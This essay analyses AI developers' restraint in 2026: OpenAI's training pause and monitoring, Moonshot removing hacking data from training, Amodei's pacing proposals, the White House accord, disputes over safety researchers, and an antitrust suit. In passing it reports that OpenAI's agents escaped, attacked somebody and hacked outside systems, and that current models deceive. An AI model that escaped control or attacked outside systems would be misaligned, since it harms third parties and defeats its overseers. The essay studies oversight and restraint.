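OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report. If a training experiment spends $100 million on running the model, monitoring adds about $20 million. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI also moved many researchers and much computing power to safety work, and its executives would not estimate how long the new procedures would delay future models.

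OpenAI's revenue growth gives a rough estimate of the rest. Revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, or about 1.2% a week. If a two-week pause delays all growth by two weeks, revenue from then on is about 2.5% lower than it would have been, or about $165 million a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the growth comes from selling existing models to more people. It would be too low if the larger run stayed on hold for months.

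OpenAI sold Astra despite the pause. 刘 reported that Altman said in August that a new model would still arrive soon and that the slowdown would affect later releases. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that GPT-6 Astra was powering a version of ChatGPT for banks by 10 September.

Some online commenters suspected that safety would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and 刘 agreed that outsiders could hardly tell such an excuse from a real safety concern. Investors had also complained that OpenAI was growing much more slowly than Anthropic, but impatient investors give a company a reason to hide a delay. Estrada also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 20% from June to July, so it did not need an excuse for weak sales at the time.

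OpenAI had less choice about pausing than the word "unilaterally" suggests. 杨 explained that its policy requires safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level during development as well as before release, so carrying on as before might have meant breaking or rewriting the policy. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause, since a second escape soon after the first could have cost it far more than $165 million a quarter in lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation. The pause therefore fits the optimists' view that commercial incentives can make a developer careful, although here they did so only after OpenAI's agents had attacked somebody.

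### The listing that OpenAI postponed

On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. A listed company can make such decisions too, but it has to defend them to investors who can sell their shares the same day.

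The timing had other explanations. Ma noted that the *New York Times* had reported in June, before the July incident, that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. A major consideration then was the offering by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then fallen sharply. War in Iran had also unsettled the markets.

Postponing its listing did not leave OpenAI without money. By the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In June, a listing might have valued it at $1 trillion. Anthropic's offering raised three times as much as OpenAI was seeking, so waiting may have left OpenAI with less to spend on computing. But postponing a listing doesn't withdraw a product or lose sales, so it is not restraint by the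 definition used here, though it could make restraint easier later.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot is a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download and run. It left cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), which means its failure rate doubled.

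The previous model scored 33%. The new one would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal, and Moonshot gave up about a sixth of that gain. So an attacker who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still has a far better tool than he had before.

Leaving material out of training is one of the few precautions that can still work after a model's weights are made public. A company that runs its model on its own computers can screen requests and ban customers who misuse the model. Users who download the weights can switch off that screening. They could also try to teach the model the missing skills, but that takes effort and suitable data.

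The restraint probably cost Moonshot little. Some security firms want a model that can attack their own systems, but most of Moonshot's users want help with programming or office work. The company may also have hoped to avoid trouble with governments, since it depends on foreign chips and could lose access to them. Still, developers compete for attention through test scores, and Moonshot chose to publish a lower score than it could have achieved.

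### The calls for a slowdown

Anthropic and OpenAI had both discussed a slower pace before the July incident. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic backed a pause in AI development on the condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same terms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly give the lead to developers that continued. OpenAI answered that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but it slowed down on its own two months later.

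The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe that Anthropic was sincere. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He had some grounds for this, because the conditions in the June proposal were so demanding that Anthropic could support a pause without ever expecting to have to carry one out.

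On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and capabilities might therefore advance faster than the work of controlling them. The July incident had also convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

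He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them could have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models show these behaviors, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His explanation answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it also means the right time to slow down came when his company was ahead.

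The essay proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent access to its offices and systems, much like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify it.

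Only the first step committed Anthropic regardless of what others did. It lets outsiders monitor the company but does not by itself slow anything down. The steps that would make Anthropic lose its lead depend on what rivals or governments do. Amodei acknowledged this openly, and he also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

*保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the proposal within days. Hassabis thought the details needed more discussion. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the AI researcher Yann LeCun were critical, and Trump opposed any limit on speed. Huang told Trump in a call during a conference that they would not let a slowdown happen. Both camps had money at stake, since a slowdown might suit developers already in the lead, while Nvidia sells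 the chips that developers use to compete.

### What the companies have done since

According to Ma, Altman told *Fortune* in September that the leading companies might soon announce a pact to slow development. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a milder, one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Basu summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

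The signatories endorsed internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. They also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of these practices. The accord therefore cost them little. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Neither account mentions a limit on speed or a penalty for a breach.

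Amodei wrote at the end of November that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. According to 吕, Altman promised in September to give evaluators similar access at OpenAI and to write a full safety plan before any training experiment that might make a model much more capable. On the third of Amodei's steps, the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not restrict what either country builds.

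In his second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. None is federal law yet. One of two steps Anthropic took on its own in the meantime was the six-week delay to its next model. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

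The same calculation as for OpenAI suggests that a six-week delay could be expensive for Anthropic. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, or about 3% a week. Delaying that growth by six weeks would leave revenue about 16% lower than otherwise, or $2.7 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. The true cost is probably smaller, since growth was already slowing and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up almost half of it.

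Better protection of the model weights is also in Anthropic's own interest, because a thief could copy in minutes what the company spent billions to make. This risk would justify some delay even at a developer that cared only about profit. Commercial self-interest explains the alignment work less well, unless customers or regulators would notice the difference it made.

The other step is an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, but he would presumably say that a longer wait makes sense only if rivals have to wait too.

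### The November models

Two months after the first essay, the companies that had supported it released the most capable models yet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally have taken about four months.

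Sceptics can fairly say that these scores show no sign that the companies had agreed to slow down. But a model released in November was probably well into development by September, and neither company had promised to hold back nearly finished models. The August pause and the November delay both affect later models. If those models arrive on the old schedule with the usual gains, the delays will have cost the companies little and gained little time. A gap in 2027 would be better evidence of restraint, though outsiders would still have to rule out ordinary technical trouble.

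Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Delaying the release at that point would have been an especially clear way to show restraint at its own expense.

### Resignations and dismissals

Employees see what a company does and does not give up for safety, so their departures are evidence about its conduct. Coxon, whose warning helped set off the September debate, thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

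Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because he knew from his job how OpenAI turned its test results into public statements. But two resignations from companies with thousands of employees are little evidence of what most of their colleagues think, since people who are satisfied with a company's caution do not usually announce that they are staying. Neither resignation contradicts the cases in the table, because a company can delay a training run and still take far more risk than its own researchers consider acceptable.

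A *New York Times* investigation published on 29 September gives more direct evidence. Basu reported that it found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. A precaution then would have cost less than the pause in August, but the executives had not yet seen an incident that showed how expensive carelessness could be.

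On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

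Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company has legitimate secrets, including methods that rivals or criminals would want. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers told METR. Whoever is right, the dispute matters for embedded evaluators because they depend on employees to explain what a test left out or which result looked odd. After three colleagues have lost their jobs in such a dispute, an engineer may prefer to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce the fear of speaking to evaluators by stating exactly what staff may tell them.

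### The race to the top

Amodei defends building frontier models at a company that fears them by arguing that one company's good practice pushes its rivals to match it, which he calls a race to the top. This pressure works partly through recruitment, since researchers can choose among employers, and sometimes through customers and the press. Amodei stressed that he does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admitted that although a leading company has more influence on its rivals, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

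Embedded evaluators are a good example of the mechanism. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and Altman promised the same within days. Six companies signed an accord that month that also recommended outside checks. OpenAI's August pause may have influenced Anthropic in turn, although Amodei did not say so.

Competition for recruits should spread cheap safety practices much more readily than expensive ones. Suppose a developer loses 20 recruits a year because it lacks some safeguard, and each recruit is worth $5 million to it. It would then pay up to $100 million a year for the safeguard. Employing a team of evaluators costs far less than that. But a rival would need some other reason to copy a six-week delay that lowered revenue by $2.7 billion in a single quarter.

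Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic prompts its rivals to race to catch up with its models as well as to copy its safety practices. If the best safety practices in the industry are still far from sufficient, as he believes, adopting them sooner does little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. He noted Amodei's concession that a company can influence others without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. Mowshowitz also suspected that job candidates praise whatever practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about them.

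Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. Its decisions in 2026 support his description. Anthropic voluntarily refused the Pentagon's terms, which was expensive, but went ahead with its listing on schedule.

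### Whether the warnings are sincere

Many commentators explained the warnings of 2026 as a plot. In one version, companies call their product dangerous to make it sound powerful. In another, they talk about extinction to distract people from harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules that only they can afford to follow.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejected all of these explanations, pointing out that researchers without any stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Alexander also cited people who had risked money for their opinions, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI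 in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders said the same things before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that when he presented a plan to avoid such a race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

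This is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about his motives for the rules he now proposes, because a person can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits his company. The story about Hedley also shows that a sincere warning may achieve little inside a company that is trying to win.

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, granted that Amodei believes what he says. But Karpf said this belief "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's listing. Karpf argued that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them as soon as they interfered with its plans.

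Karpf was especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and will not want to have annoyed the people who make hiring decisions. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluator a competitive salary instead, the evaluator depends on them directly. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse.

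Paying for evaluators need not be an obstacle. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about half an hour in the third quarter. If every developer paid into a common fund, and a public body used it to choose and pay the evaluators, the evaluators would not depend on the company they were watching. A similar arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Karpf's criticism therefore applies to evaluators whom a developer invites and can dismiss. Amodei has proposed that the law require evaluators.

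The suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis, because the same safety spending takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A safety programme costing $50 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's. 吕 reported the worry that high standards would keep start-ups, universities and open-source projects away from frontier models. But Amodei has also asked for things that a company seeking protection would normally resist. In passages that Mowshowitz quoted, Amodei wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield a developer from lawsuits.

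LeCun, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, recalled that in 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company delayed the full release of GPT-2, a much weaker model, for fear of misuse. LeCun had laughed at the decision then, and he said people should laugh again now. The episode suggests that some developers will hold back a model too readily. It is also evidence against the theory that Amodei became cautious only when Anthropic was about to sell shares.

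### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because their customers then get less for their money.

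The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Each company can lawfully delay its own model, even if it hopes others will do the same. Several executives who praise the same essay in one weekend have not necessarily made a deal. The November releases may help the defence, since they make it harder to argue that a slowdown harmed customers.

The case still shows why a common limit is hard to arrange without a government. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. He was right about precautions that a company can take alone, such as OpenAI's monitoring, and companies can probably share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour without much legal risk. An agreement not to train larger models before June would be legally riskier, because it restricts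 competition directly, whatever its purpose.

In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety discussions are lawful, but it would not let developers agree on a slower pace. A developer that wants its rivals to wait would therefore still have to persuade lawmakers to require it.
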